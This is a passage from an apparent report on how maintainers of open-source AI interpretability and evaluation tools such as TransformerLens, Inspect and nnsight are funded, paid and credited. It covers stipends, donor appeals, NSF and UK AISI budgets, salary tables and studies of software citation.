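The fund generally expected grantees to work full time, about as intensively as employees of safety organisations, but it did not employ them or provide health insurance, an office or administrative support. Caleb Parikh, then director of EA Funds, acknowledged that a stipend was often less secure than a job. Some fund managers also considered a job the better option. When Thomas Larsen evaluated a $50,000 research stipend for Joseph Bloom, who later developed SAELens, he encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs as well because he thought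 people were generally more productive in an organisation.

Managers often started from 70 percent of what the person would earn in industry for similar work in the same place. They wanted stipends high enough that good people would not take industry jobs instead, but low enough to put off anyone looking for easy money. At that rate, an engineer who could earn $150,000 would get about $105,000. But self-employed people have to cover costs that an employer would otherwise pay, such as health insurance and payroll taxes, and Oliver Habryka, another manager, thought they needed 20 to 40 percent more than an employee to make up for it. By his estimate, the $105,000 is worth a salary of $75,000 to $87,500, which is 42 to 50 percent below industry pay.

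Grantees could reapply when their money ran out, but renewal was not guaranteed. Some did this successfully for years. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), the next report in the series, mentions Logan Smith, a researcher whom the fund had supported for two years at $40,000 every six months. But the fund's income fluctuated. In early July 2023 it had about $993,000 in reserve, after spending roughly $1 million a month that spring, and it had put on hold the weakest 40 percent of the grants it would otherwise have made. Anyone whose stipend ended that summer was reapplying to a fund with about a month's money left. Between the two reports, the fund's acceptance rate fell from 37 to 19 percent.

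### Paying for TransformerLens

At the end of March 2024, Bloom asked Meyer to take over TransformerLens. Meyer started part time, and about a month later he wrote that he hoped to work on it full time for at least a year. In a grant dated April 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund reportedly gave him $90,000 for a year, or $7,500 a month before tax. If the fund applied its 70 percent rule, it estimated his industry salary at about $129,000, which would be low for an American engineer with nearly 15 years' experience but high in many other countries.

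Bryce Meyer had very likely received an earlier grant. For the second quarter of 2023, EA Funds' public database lists $50,000 for a grantee of that name, as six months' salary to build and improve open-source interpretability tools. In spring 2024, Meyer wrote that his involvement in AI safety had grown mainly over the previous nine months, or since about August 2023, so the grantee could be someone else with the same name. But the name and subject both match, and a grant decision in June would fit with a start in August.

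The dates on such records are imprecise. One grant aggregator dates the $50,000 grant to April 2023, but Meyer is not among the named grantees in the fund's own list through the end of that month, so "April" probably means the start of the quarter. The same may be true of the $90,000 grant, which would put that decision between April and June 2024. Payment can also come later than the decision. The fund approved a $220,000 stipend for another researcher, Alexander Turner, in April 2023 and had not paid it when Bergal and colleagues published their report that summer. If Meyer's year of funding began around July 2024, it ended just as he made his next appeal.

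That appeal went up on Manifund in July 2025. Donors there include "regrantors", who give away a larger donor's money at their own discretion. Meyer asked for $10,000 to spend two months on `TransformerBridge`, the wrapper around Hugging Face models, and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. Further money would pay for continued support of the library, and the full $30,000 would let him manage it for the rest of 2025.

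The $30,000 was Meyer's funding goal and may not be the amount he received. Neel Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, wrote that he had funded the first two months, and Austin Chen of Manifund added a small donation. Nanda disclosed that he had created TransformerLens and that several of his projects would benefit from the work, although he had no financial interest in it. Another supporter counted more than 500 public repositories that relied on the library, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and METR.

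If the full sum had arrived and Fabian had kept his $3,000, Meyer would have had $27,000 for about six months:

| Grant or request | Amount | Period | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2023 (probably Meyer) | $50,000 | 6 months | $8,333 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2024 | $90,000 | 12 months | $7,500 |
| Manifund, first stage for Meyer, 2025 | $10,000 | 2 months | $5,000 |
| Manifund, full goal without Fabian's share | $27,000 | about 6 months | $4,500 |

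The monthly rate in the full appeal is 40 percent below the 2024 stipend. The appeal doesn't set Meyer's hours, so he may have planned to work fewer. He may also have had other income, or asked for what he thought small donors would give.

In a later update Meyer announced the beta version and wrote, without naming the funder, that full-time development was now funded through the end of the year. The beta covered 90 percent of the old version's uses, but the team wanted to cover all of them before the official release. That took until April 2026, nine months after the appeal. By then Larson had replaced Meyer, who needed to step back.

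Meyer led his request with the redesign and proposed spending any leftover money on ordinary upkeep of the library, which hundreds of projects relied on. That was probably sensible, because donors can picture a new wrapper that supports thousands of models more easily than another six months of bug reports.

### Bridge money for Inspect Evals

Arcadia Impact mostly needed money for upkeep, so it had less choice about what to emphasize in its appeal. In autumn 2025 it asked donors on Manifund for $50,000 to keep Inspect Evals going from September to November. Its contract with the UK AI Security Institute would bring in £53,000 for those months, enough for the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff, though it had asked the institute to fund 3.0. The donations would raise the budget to £90,000 and bring the team to the size it wanted.

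That works out at £10,000 per full-time month, or about $13,500 at the exchange rate implied by the appeal. Meyer's first-stage request was $5,000 a month. The figures aren't quite comparable, because Arcadia's budget covers an engineering manager and a technical lead as well as the engineers who fix bugs. Still, the gap gives some idea of how cheap a lone maintainer on a stipend is, and how much of an organised team's costs the stipend leaves out.

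Arcadia justified the sum with its own records. To answer more than 80 percent of pull requests and bug reports within its deadlines, it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time, presumably per week, and it was on track for fewer than 45. The estimate left out growing demand and occasional urgent requests from prominent users that needed an answer within about a day. Without the money, Arcadia expected to have to cut either its engineers' hours, which would almost stop reviews and fixes, or the managers who coordinated the engineers.

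The appeal reached its target. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from his regranting budget, and Nanda gave the last $20,000. Hobbhahn wrote that the project deserved "hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars" from a large funder, and Nanda agreed that a larger funder should take over in the longer term. Nanda also said that evaluations were not his field and that he was relying partly on the endorsements.

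Arcadia planned to spend part of the three months working out how to raise money for the period that followed. This is an easily overlooked drawback of short grants, because the people who write the next appeal would often otherwise be reviewing code. The appeal lists Celia Waggoner, the engineering manager, for about 20 hours a week, and those hours had to cover communications, priorities and code review as well.

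Nanda's name appears on both appeals. His judgement may well be good, and a regrantor can act in days on a request that would take a foundation months, but the maintainers of two of the field's shared tools turned to the same person for continued funding within a few months of each other.

### A new fund for new projects

In 2026 EA Funds closed the Long-Term Future Fund and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new, full-time team under Lowe Lundin. According to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, the old fund no longer accepts applications or donations. The new fund started with about $1 million, as much as the old fund spent each month in the spring of 2023, and is trying to raise much more. The starting money would pay for 11 stipends of the size reported for Meyer if the fund spent it on nothing else.

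Lundin's team expects to make grants mostly below $150,000 and rarely above $300,000, a size that suits an individual. It promises quick, reliable replies, though it won't commit to a number of days until it has some experience, and it plans to publish a report on its grants every quarter. Both would help a maintainer whose money runs out in six weeks.

Maintenance is harder to fund this way because the fund emphasises new work. EA Funds invites applications from individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with a new idea, and describes the fund as a place for "anyone starting something new". It doesn't rule out maintenance, though it does currently rule out biosecurity projects unconnected to AI. But a maintainer who wants to spend a third year reviewing pull requests has nothing new to describe. `TransformerBridge` would have been an easy fit in 2025, but keeping it working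 with each version of Hugging Face's software would be a much harder one.

A rule that funds redesigns but not upkeep can also give maintainers a reason to propose redesigns, or to describe upkeep as redesign. Every redesign disrupts users' work to some extent, as TransformerLens 3.0 did with its renamed hooks and changed weights. There is no evidence that Meyer or Larson redesigned the library to get funding, and users had been complaining about the old design since 2024. But the next applicants will face this incentive. Its strength depends on how Lundin's team interprets its criteria, which should become clearer from the first quarterly report, due before the end of 2026.

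The old fund sometimes paid for upkeep. In April 2023 it awarded Said Achmiz $60,000 for a year of developing and maintaining resources used by the effective altruism and rationality communities. That comes to $5,000 a month, the same as Meyer's first-stage request two years later. The fund also gave Sviatoslav Chalnev a six-month stipend for interpretability research combined with work on open-source tools, according to Longterm Wiki (2026). Its longest commitment to upkeep was probably a $3,000 grant to store a copy of a dataset of alignment research in the Arctic World Archive for five years, though an archived dataset needs much less upkeep than a code library.

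The managers argued over a larger grant of $99,330 for a year to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that runs about 15 websites and other projects for people interested in AI safety. Of this, $66,000 paid for the equivalent of 1.25 full-time people to build and maintain the projects. The manager in charge of the application strongly supported it, but two others who studied it in detail doubted that it met the fund's standard, and some worried that the group was spread across too many projects. Habryka backed the grant, although no single project in it excited him, because he thought good infrastructure work often provides "illegible and diffuse support" and he had heard from many people who had benefited. The managers approved the grant by vote.

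Zhang and colleagues explain that the fund tended to prefer grants that one manager loved and the others felt neutral about over grants that everyone mildly approved of. This helps unusual ideas get funded, but maintenance more often gets mild approval from everyone, so it needs a champion like Habryka. The fund had also raised its standard for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's parts produce its behaviour, because other funders had moved into the area. TransformerLens is mainly a tool for that research. Zhang and colleagues call the change mild or moderate, and if the reported $90,000 is right, Meyer's grant was approved after the change.

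### What the larger funders pay for

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety. It also funded smaller grantmakers, supplying about 45 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022. The fund then distanced itself from Coefficient Giving so that grantees would depend less on a single source.

Its own interpretability grants are larger. Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* (2024) records a grant of $737,000 over two years for work led by Atticus Geiger. This is about $31,000 a month, four times the stipend reported for Meyer. The money is for interpretability research, open-source course materials and a mentoring programme. A group like this may also write and maintain software, but maintenance is not among the grant's stated purposes.

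Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research in 2025, from quick grants for paid access to models up to seed funding for new research organisations. Applications closed that April. Open Philanthropy had also paid Arcadia to coordinate the volunteers who wrote evaluations for Inspect Evals. This came closer to supporting a tool, but the money went towards adding evaluations to the collection.

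Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects lasting one to three years (*Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability*, 2026). Individuals anywhere in the world could apply. The funding was for new methods of detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in AI models, so a maintainer would have needed a research idea or a place on someone else's team.

A maintainer's needs fall between these programmes. Three years at $90,000 a year comes to $270,000, which is almost twice the Transformative AI Fund's usual upper limit and below the minimum that Schmidt Sciences set. EA Funds argues that its fund is needed partly because large institutions can rarely assess small grants or reply within weeks, but it leaves established organisations to those institutions. Mature tools with one or two maintainers therefore fit neither, because they are too small for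 the institutions and too old for the fund.

### The case for longer grants

Funders have decent reasons for preferring new work. EA Funds expects far more money to reach AI safety soon, citing Nan Ransohoff's estimate that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give away. It thinks the field has too few organisations that could use such sums well. New organisations usually start with small amounts, and a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot happens. Most of these grants will achieve little, so a few big successes have to justify the rest.

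Parikh raised a further worry when he assessed a workshop run by Conjecture, an AI company. An organisation with flexible money will show a funder its most attractive project, and if the funder pays for it, the organisation can spend its own money on something the funder likes less. He cut his estimate of the grant's value to about a quarter, partly because the money might not have made much difference. The same doubt applies to Inspect. METR and Apollo already pay engineers who fix it and could probably pay for more if they had to, so a grant might only save them money.

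The objection that grants displace money users would otherwise pay is weaker for TransformerLens. Nanda wrote the library for people without an industry job, and students and independent researchers are unlikely to pool their money to hire a maintainer. Callum McDougall, who used it to create the ARENA training course, called keeping such libraries running "a neglected and difficult task" when he endorsed Meyer's appeal. If each user gains too little to pay for maintenance, a grant doesn't displace much.

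The history of both tools also suggests that two or three months is too short for a grant. Meyer planned for two months, but the release took nine. Arcadia had to plan its staffing around a contract that ended in November while looking for what would follow it. Users commit for longer than that, as Apollo did when it moved all its new evaluations to Inspect, expecting several years of support. These funders have given longer grants, but mostly for research. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 towards two years of work and John Burden $209,501 for two years of technical safety research, and the grant to Geiger's group also ran for two years.

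The best argument against giving a maintainer a multi-year grant is that people leave. Meyer was primary maintainer for about 22 months. If a funder had given him a three-year grant in 2024, more than a year of funding would have remained when he stepped back, and someone would have had to decide whether it belonged to him or to the library. A tool can also lose its users to a better one, and a funder who pays year by year can stop when that happens.

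A funder could deal with most of this by making the grant to the project. Alignment Ecosystem Development received its money through Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor that holds and administers funds for projects. TransformerLens could use a similar arrangement to pay whoever holds the maintainer's job, with a yearly review to check that people still use the library. This would involve a sponsor's fee and some paperwork, but a new maintainer would have a salary without first having to appeal for funding.

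## Government budgets and salaried posts

Some maintainers receive publicly funded salaries instead of stipends. Northeastern University employs the NDIF engineers using a US federal award that ends on a fixed date. AISI's members of the Inspect team are civil servants, paid from a budget that the British government plans several years ahead.

### The award behind NDIF

NSF announced NDIF as a $9 million grant to Northeastern. HigherGov's entry for the award, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, lists it as a cooperative agreement, which involves the agency more actively than an ordinary grant does. The award runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028. NSF formally committed $1,609,400 at the start, and the total had reached $6,191,643 by 12 August 2025, when the entry was last changed. NSF may well have added to it since.

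The announced and obligated sums differ because Congress normally funds NSF one year at a time. The agency can plan a four-year project, but it usually commits the money in instalments as each year's budget arrives. Later instalments depend on available funds and the project's progress. AI Analytics, a site that republishes federal award data, lists a similar agreement, started in July 2026, with the University of California San Diego. NSF estimated its total at $24.5 million and had obligated $11 million.

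By August 2025, about a third of the way through NDIF's four-year award, NSF had committed $6.19 million of the $9 million, or 69 percent. At an even $2.25 million a year, that would last about 33 months, until the end of January 2027. It may last longer, because the team was still hiring in its first year and probably spent less than the average. Most or all of the remaining $2.8 million has to come from NSF's budgets for 2026 and later.

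The award covers the NDIF service and the nnsight library, where the engineers do most of their work, and a national training programme. According to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*, students who attend the workshops are meant to support researchers at their own institutions afterwards. The $2.25 million a year therefore pays for the training programme and graduate students as well as the engineers and, as in most federal research awards, the university's overheads.

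NSF planned no subawards, so Northeastern does not pass part of the money to another institution. NDIF depends on NSF for both its engineers and its machines, because the computers in Illinois belong to a separate NSF project. A cut to NSF's supercomputing programmes could hurt the service even if Northeastern's award stayed intact.

### NSF's budget since 2025

The White House has twice asked Congress to cut NSF by more than half. Congress gave the agency $9.06 billion for fiscal year 2025, according to George Mason University. For 2026, the president requested $3.9 billion and Congress approved $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. For 2027, which began in October 2026, he requested $3.96 billion. The House bill would provide $7 billion, a 20 percent cut, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations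 Analysis* (2026).

Senate appropriators published their own draft in November, with a modest increase for NSF, according to McKenzie's (2026) *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*. Congress has until 11 December to settle the budget or extend the stopgap law that holds agencies at their 2026 levels. Julia Martin, whose law firm represents schools, said in Lieberman's (2026) *Averting a Shutdown, Congress Punts Federal Spending Decisions to December* that such level funding is hard to overturn afterwards. Judging by the past year, the final figure seems unlikely to be close to the president's request.

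NSF research programmes have lost funding even though Congress has protected most of the agency's budget. Mervis (2026) reported in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* that the agency was trimming hundreds of basic research programmes by 20 to 30 percent or more in a year when its overall budget fell by 3 percent. His unnamed sources suspected that NSF wanted the money for a new $1.5 billion initiative to turn discoveries into products. NSF declined to comment.

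Mervis relies mainly on an 18 June memo from the NSF unit that funds mathematics and physical sciences. The unit had lost 30 percent of its budget, and its head warned that centres and facilities would suffer along with ordinary research grants. Programme managers did not learn what they could spend until mid-June, five months after Congress approved the budget. By then, according to Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal research funding, NSF had awarded about an eighth as much in new grants as it had by the same point a year earlier.

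The computing side of NSF funds NDIF, so the memo does not show what happened to NDIF's funders. NDIF also already had its award, which a slump in new grants does not directly affect. A cut to the programmes that fund existing projects could still delay or shrink the remaining instalments.

The closest comparison is an AI institute for weather research, a collaboration of seven universities that had received $20 million from NSF and expected $20 million more over the next five years. Riddle, in *The federal government ends funding for an ambitious AI project*, interviewed its director, Amy McGovern, who learned by email one June that NSF would not renew the funding. The White House budget office accused the project of putting "climate change hysteria" into AI models. Kevin Johnson, who had recently left NSF, didn't know why the agency dropped the project, but he said the threat of cuts had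 "absolutely affected" decisions in his division. A budget request can therefore harm NDIF even if Congress later rejects it.

In the 2024 announcement of NDIF, an NSF programme director said that the project matched the goals of the White House's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. But his administration has promised to invest more in AI, and research on how large models work is a less obvious target for budget cuts than climate research.

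None of these accounts lists NDIF among the projects that lost money. By August 2025, NSF had raised its commitment to more than two thirds of the announced sum, and the service was adding features in April 2026. NDIF seems to have kept its funding through the first year of the dispute. The evidence for 2026 is weaker, since the service could have kept running on money NSF had committed earlier.

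The White House budget office has proposed a change to federal grant rules that could also affect it. The change would give political appointees more say over research awards and make it easier for agencies to end them "for convenience" (Akin, *OMB Reaches For Congress's Purse Strings But December Is Coming*). The stopgap law blocks the change until the law expires. If the rule later takes effect and covers existing agreements, an agency could end one early without showing that the project had failed.

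### When the award ends

The award's public description includes no commitment by Northeastern to keep the engineers after 30 April 2028. University staff funded by a research award commonly depend on winning another, and the weather institute's case shows that a project can do well and still not get one.

The timing of the federal budget adds to the risk. Fiscal year 2028 starts in October 2027, seven months before the agreement ends, and money for a successor would probably have to come from that year's budget. Lieberman notes that in recent years Congress has not finished its full-year budget until February or March. If NSF programme managers then waited five months for their allocations, as some did in 2026, they would not know their budgets until July or August, after the engineers' funding had run out. NSF often lets projects spend leftover money for up to a year past their planned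 end, but this would help only if the team had money left.

Northeastern could also move the engineers to other work. The university hires research software engineers for other projects, including one in 2025 to set up AI systems in up to 200 homes in Atlanta. This would protect an engineer's income, but nnsight and NDIF would lose that person's time. Volunteers could maintain nnsight because its code is open, but NDIF needs dedicated staff to keep it running.

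### AISI's settlement

The British institute, AISI, gets its money from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In October 2025 DSIT (2025) published its research budgets up to March 2030, which include £66 million for AISI in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. DSIT describes this funding in a footnote as enough to maintain current operations.

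That is a cut of 9 percent followed by a freeze. With inflation at 2 percent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27. DSIT's total research budget, by contrast, grows in real terms over the period. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute's website still listed its funding as £66 million a year, perhaps because nobody had updated the page.

DSIT treats these figures as a guide, and can move money between years or take it away from work that isn't delivering. A general election is also due by the summer of 2029, before the four years end, and a new government could change the plan. Even so, AISI's managers can plan posts several years ahead with some confidence, while NSF's managers have had to wait for Congress to approve one of several very different budgets.

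The government has since promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). The Treasury did not say what period the money covers. If DSIT spread it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI would have £100 million a year instead of £60 million. The Treasury says the money is for research, technical standards and testing new AI systems. Inspect supports all of that work, but the announcement sets aside no money for open-source software.

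A large and fairly steady budget does not guarantee steady funding for each tool. AISI's autumn 2025 contract with Arcadia Impact cost the equivalent of £212,000 a year, about 0.3 percent of the institute's £66 million budget, and left Arcadia appealing to private donors for Inspect Evals. The institute could have afforded the rest of what Arcadia wanted, so the shortfall probably came from AISI's priorities or contracting arrangements.

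### What an AISI engineer earns

The AISI team that works on Inspect advertises five pay levels. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, depending on the role and the engineer's experience. Each salary consists of a base and a technical allowance. The institute also makes a pension contribution of 28.97 percent of the base. The last column shows that contribution for each level, to the nearest £10.

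| Level | Salary | Base | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,540 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,720 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,850 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,610 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,610 |

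An engineer at the bottom of Level 5 earns £105,000, of which £61,620 is base salary. The institute contributes 28.97 percent of the base to the engineer's pension, about £17,850 a year, which brings the combined cost of salary and pension to about £122,850. The contribution would be about £12,570 higher if it were calculated on the whole salary. The actual contribution is 17 percent of the full salary, which is still generous by the standards of private employers in Britain.

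Pay rises within a level increase only the allowance, so an engineer who goes from £105,000 to £115,000 at Level 5 gets the same pension contribution as before. So does someone who moves from Level 6 to Level 7, since the two levels have the same base salary.

Civil servants normally join a pension scheme called alpha. For each year of service, it adds 2.32 percent of that year's pensionable pay to the member's annual pension. A year on a base of £61,620 adds about £1,430, before adjustments for inflation, and a year on £105,000 would add about £2,440. After five years, the engineer would have a pension of roughly £7,150 a year instead of £12,180.

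Someone who plans to stay for two or three years may not mind, since the allowance is paid as ordinary income and the lost pension is small. The loss is considerable for someone who hopes to spend a career maintaining government software. They can put part of the allowance into a private pension, but the institute does not contribute to it.

AISI probably splits salaries into a base and an allowance so that it can compete for engineers while keeping the base close to ordinary civil service pay. At Level 7 the allowance makes up almost half the salary. AISI does not explain in its advertisement how it reviews the allowance, or whether engineers can keep it if they move to another government job. Civil service employers often tie such payments to a particular post, so an engineer would do well to ask before accepting.

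Ten engineers at the bottom of Level 5 would cost about £1.2 million a year in salaries and pensions, or 2 percent of AISI's £60 million budget. AISI would also have to pay other employment costs, but it could clearly afford a dedicated Inspect team even with its budget frozen. So the team's size depends mostly on how AISI's managers weigh Inspect against their other projects.

AISI gives direct employees at least 25 days of annual leave, paid parental leave, and time and money for training. It says terms may differ for people who join on secondment or by other routes. Civil servants at risk of redundancy can use a scheme that helps them get interviews for other government jobs, while people whose stipends run out have no comparable help.

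### Comparing the pay

Northeastern University's pay is much harder to determine. In June 2025 the university advertised for a research software engineer at grade 110S. The post was in the college that houses NDIF, but it was for the Atlanta project. The university wanted a computer science degree and four to six years of experience. The copy of the advertisement on the jobs site Rise leaves the salary range blank and gives the site's own estimate of $80,000 to $120,000.

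That estimate is only a rough guide, and NDIF's posts may be on other grades. It comes to between £59,000 and £89,000 at about $1.35 to the pound, the rate implied by Arcadia's 2025 appeal, which overlaps with AISI's Levels 3 and 4. NDIF's principal engineer presumably earns more than a research software engineer with a few years' experience. Northeastern also offers medical insurance, retirement benefits and help with tuition fees. The insurance is worth more to an American engineer than to a British one, who can use the National Health Service.

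AISI's lowest salary, £65,000 for a Level 3 engineer, is about $88,000 at the same exchange rate, close to Bryce Meyer's reported one-year stipend of $90,000. The AISI engineer also gets a pension contribution, paid leave and colleagues who can review their code. Meyer's long experience might have qualified him for a considerably higher level.

Arcadia's budget of £10,000 per full-time month, including management, comes to £120,000 a year, slightly less than the £122,850 in salary and pension for an AISI engineer at the bottom of Level 5. A contractor on such a budget may have to pay for their own pension and holidays, so the cost to the institute is a poor guide to the contractor's take-home pay.

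Leading AI companies generally pay experienced engineers far more than any of these employers, often partly in shares. AISI recruits from the same pool and advertises that some of its staff came from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. It offers recruits access to several companies' models before release, a direct route to the prime minister's office, and "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure". These benefits may matter less to an engineer who spends their days on bug reports and broken interfaces than to a researcher who can choose what to study.

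## How the work is credited compared with research

Scientists get credit mainly through papers. Each paper has a fixed list of authors, later papers cite it, and databases such as Google Scholar count the citations. Universities and many funders use those counts, or measures based on them, when they decide whom to hire, promote and fund.

A common measure is the h-index, the largest number *h* for which a person has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. A researcher with six papers cited 20 times each has an h-index of 6. An engineer who spent the same years on one tool, and whose only paper describes it, has an h-index of 1 even if that paper has a thousand citations. The measure favors people who publish many separate papers, while a maintainer mostly improves the same software.

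A tool also keeps changing after the paper about it is published. *Best practices in software citation* (Van-Lane, Broekgaarden and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a NASA-funded workshop of researchers, developers, librarians and journal editors, objects to citing software only through a paper about it, because the paper's author list leaves out everyone who joined later. Readers also can't tell which version the researchers ran. For example, TransformerLens had the wrong rotary base for the Llama 3.1 models until October 2024. If a paper from that year cites the library without a version number, readers can't tell from the citation whether the error affected the paper's activations.

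### Who the tools ask people to cite

The maintainers of each tool publish a reference for researchers to copy into their papers. The four below differ a good deal:

| Tool | Authors in the suggested reference | Year | What it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Neel Nanda, Joseph Bloom | 2022 | The code |
| SAELens | Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong, David Chanin | 2024 | The code |
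| nnsight and NDIF | 20 people | 2024 or 2025 | A paper |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | 2024 | The code |

The TransformerLens front page lists Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson as maintainers at the top, but the suggested citation at the bottom includes neither. Meyer designed the `TransformerBridge` in version 3.0, and Larson finished it. A researcher who uses it and follows the citation instructions will credit only Nanda and Bloom, who led the project before April 2024.

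The same page credits Nanda alone with creating the library, so Bloom is presumably in the reference because he developed and maintained it afterwards. If so, the project has credited a maintainer this way before. The omission of Meyer and Larson looks like an oversight, since the page's credits section also leaves Larson out and still lists Meyer as the only maintainer. Meyer and Larson are best placed to correct the reference, but they may feel awkward about adding themselves.

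The recommended citation in an older SAELens package description, *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, names Bloom and Chanin. The current SAELens citation also names Tigges and Duong, and is still dated 2024. Duong is apparently the independent developer who had 28 pull requests merged into the main Inspect framework, but Inspect's citation names no individuals.

Researchers credit nnsight by citing the paper that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025. All three engineers whom NDIF listed on its staff in March 2026 are among the paper's 20 authors, with Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman first, Michael Ripa seventh and Adam Belfki eighth. They therefore get the same kind of credit as the professors and students who worked on the paper, and a university hiring committee would know how to interpret it.

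That author list has two versions, however. NDIF still asks users to cite the 2024 preprint on the package page for nnsight 0.8.4, from November 2026, but asks for the conference paper by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues on its own website. Both list 20 authors, but Sumeet Multani is only on the preprint and Dmitrii Troitskii is only on the conference paper, so a researcher who copies the reference from the package page gives Troitskii no credit. Ripa and Belfki were 12th and 13th on the preprint.

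Both versions of the paper also predate the redesign that replaced its main technical idea, the intervention graph. Engineers who joined the project after 2025 get no credit when someone cites the paper, even if they wrote most of the code that person ran.

Inspect's suggested reference names the UK AI Security Institute as the only author, as does the institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), the package page for a release that September. An institution's name doesn't go out of date when staff leave, as a list of names can, and the credit gives the institute something to show the ministers who fund it. But it hides a very uneven division of labour. Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai* counts 1,613 pull requests from 155 accounts by about September 2025. Two accounts that evidently belong to J.J. Allaire opened 655 of them, or 41 percent, and an account called dragonstyle opened another 345. Citing Inspect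 correctly adds nothing to either person's citation record.

### How often papers cite the tools

There seems to be no published count of how many interpretability or evaluation papers name the tools they used, cite them formally or thank the maintainers. The projects' own lists are a poor substitute. TransformerLens's front page shows eight pieces of research that involved the library. Nanda is an author of five of them, and those with dates are all from 2023. NDIF lists 32 papers that used its service, far fewer than the 1,000 citations it claims, and some users have probably never told the team about their work.

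In their paper on running Inspect Evals, Abbas and colleagues properly cite both tools, crediting Inspect to the institute and Inspect Evals jointly to the institute, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. They also cite the papers behind the individual benchmarks they discuss.

The people who did the maintenance appear in the acknowledgements. Abbas and colleagues thank Allaire and Charles Teague for their mentorship, Matt Fisher and three others as maintainers and project managers, and the outside contributors as a group. Fisher, whom Arcadia described as its main senior engineer on the project, is not one of the paper's three authors. That may be fair, since authors normally help to write the paper. But citation databases count only the reference list, so the acknowledgements don't affect anyone's record.

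Tools that run underneath other tools are the easiest to leave out of citations. Someone who trains a sparse autoencoder with SAELens may never call TransformerLens directly, even though SAELens relied on it. *A Practical Primer on Software Citation in Research* (Van-Lane et al., 2026) advises researchers to cite the packages they used directly, plus any underlying one that played a distinctive part in the results, rather than every package. This is sensible, because a complete list could run to hundreds. As a result, someone who runs a benchmark from Inspect Evals might cite the benchmark's paper and the collection but not Inspect itself.

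Someone could fairly easily measure how often papers cite the software they use, because research code is often public and shows which libraries it loads. A student could randomly sample public repositories that rely on TransformerLens, find the accompanying papers and check whether each one cites the library.

### Studies of research software

The most recent large study concerns authorship. In *Code Contribution and Credit in Science*, Brown, Slaughter and Weber (2025) linked 138,596 papers to their code repositories, using data from late 2024. About 94 percent of the pairs came from Papers with Code, a site that linked papers to their code. They trained a model to match each paper's authors with the accounts that contributed to its repository. For the main analysis, they kept 19,900 papers with at least one citation, three to 11 authors, and no code changes after a cutoff date.

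In 5,694 of these papers, or 28.6 percent, at least one code contributor matched no author. Some of these people were probably authors whom the model had missed, although Brown and colleagues describe the papers as having contributors who received no formal authorship. When they checked 200 of the unmatched people by hand, 78 were clearly not authors and 61 probably were. The public profiles of the other 61 didn't contain enough information to decide. Applying these shares to the 28.6 percent suggests that between 11 and 20 percent of papers had an uncredited contributor, or a little more, because some papers had several unmatched people.

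Many of the confirmed non-authors had also contributed fairly little. Even the most active quarter of them made only about 11 percent of a repository's commits. Research teams could reasonably disagree about whether that deserves authorship.

Brown and colleagues then compared the h-indexes of people with at least three papers in the data. After adjusting for the number of publications, they found that people who had contributed code to all of their papers had an h-index 62 percent lower than people who had never contributed any. For those who had coded for fewer than half of their papers, it was 27 percent lower.

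Seniority probably explains much of this gap, because senior scientists often come last in the author list and leave the programming to junior colleagues. About 70 percent of first authors in the study contributed code, compared with 8 percent of last authors. Among people who were usually first authors, the gap between those who always coded and those who never did shrank to 22 percent, and those who coded occasionally had an h-index 15 percent higher than non-coders. The models didn't adjust for career length, so seniority could still explain some of the remaining gap.

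For maintainers, the study's biggest limitation is that the researchers dropped every repository still changing more than 90 days after publication, because long-running projects attract contributors who had nothing to do with the paper. This rule excludes any tool with continuing maintenance, such as TransformerLens or Inspect. In the wider data set, the median time between a repository's creation and its latest change was 53 days for preprints and 114 days for research articles. Most research code is evidently finished quickly, and the study provides little information about the people who maintain the rest.

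Studies of software citation draw mainly on biology and medicine. According to Van-Lane and colleagues, large studies from 2021 and 2023 found that only 16 to 25 percent of software mentions came with a formal citation. Howison and Bullard's 2016 study of 90 biology articles found 31 to 43 percent. Of the formal citations, 84 to 89 percent pointed to an article instead of the software. These studies cover only software that was mentioned, so the share of all software use that leads to a citation is probably lower still.

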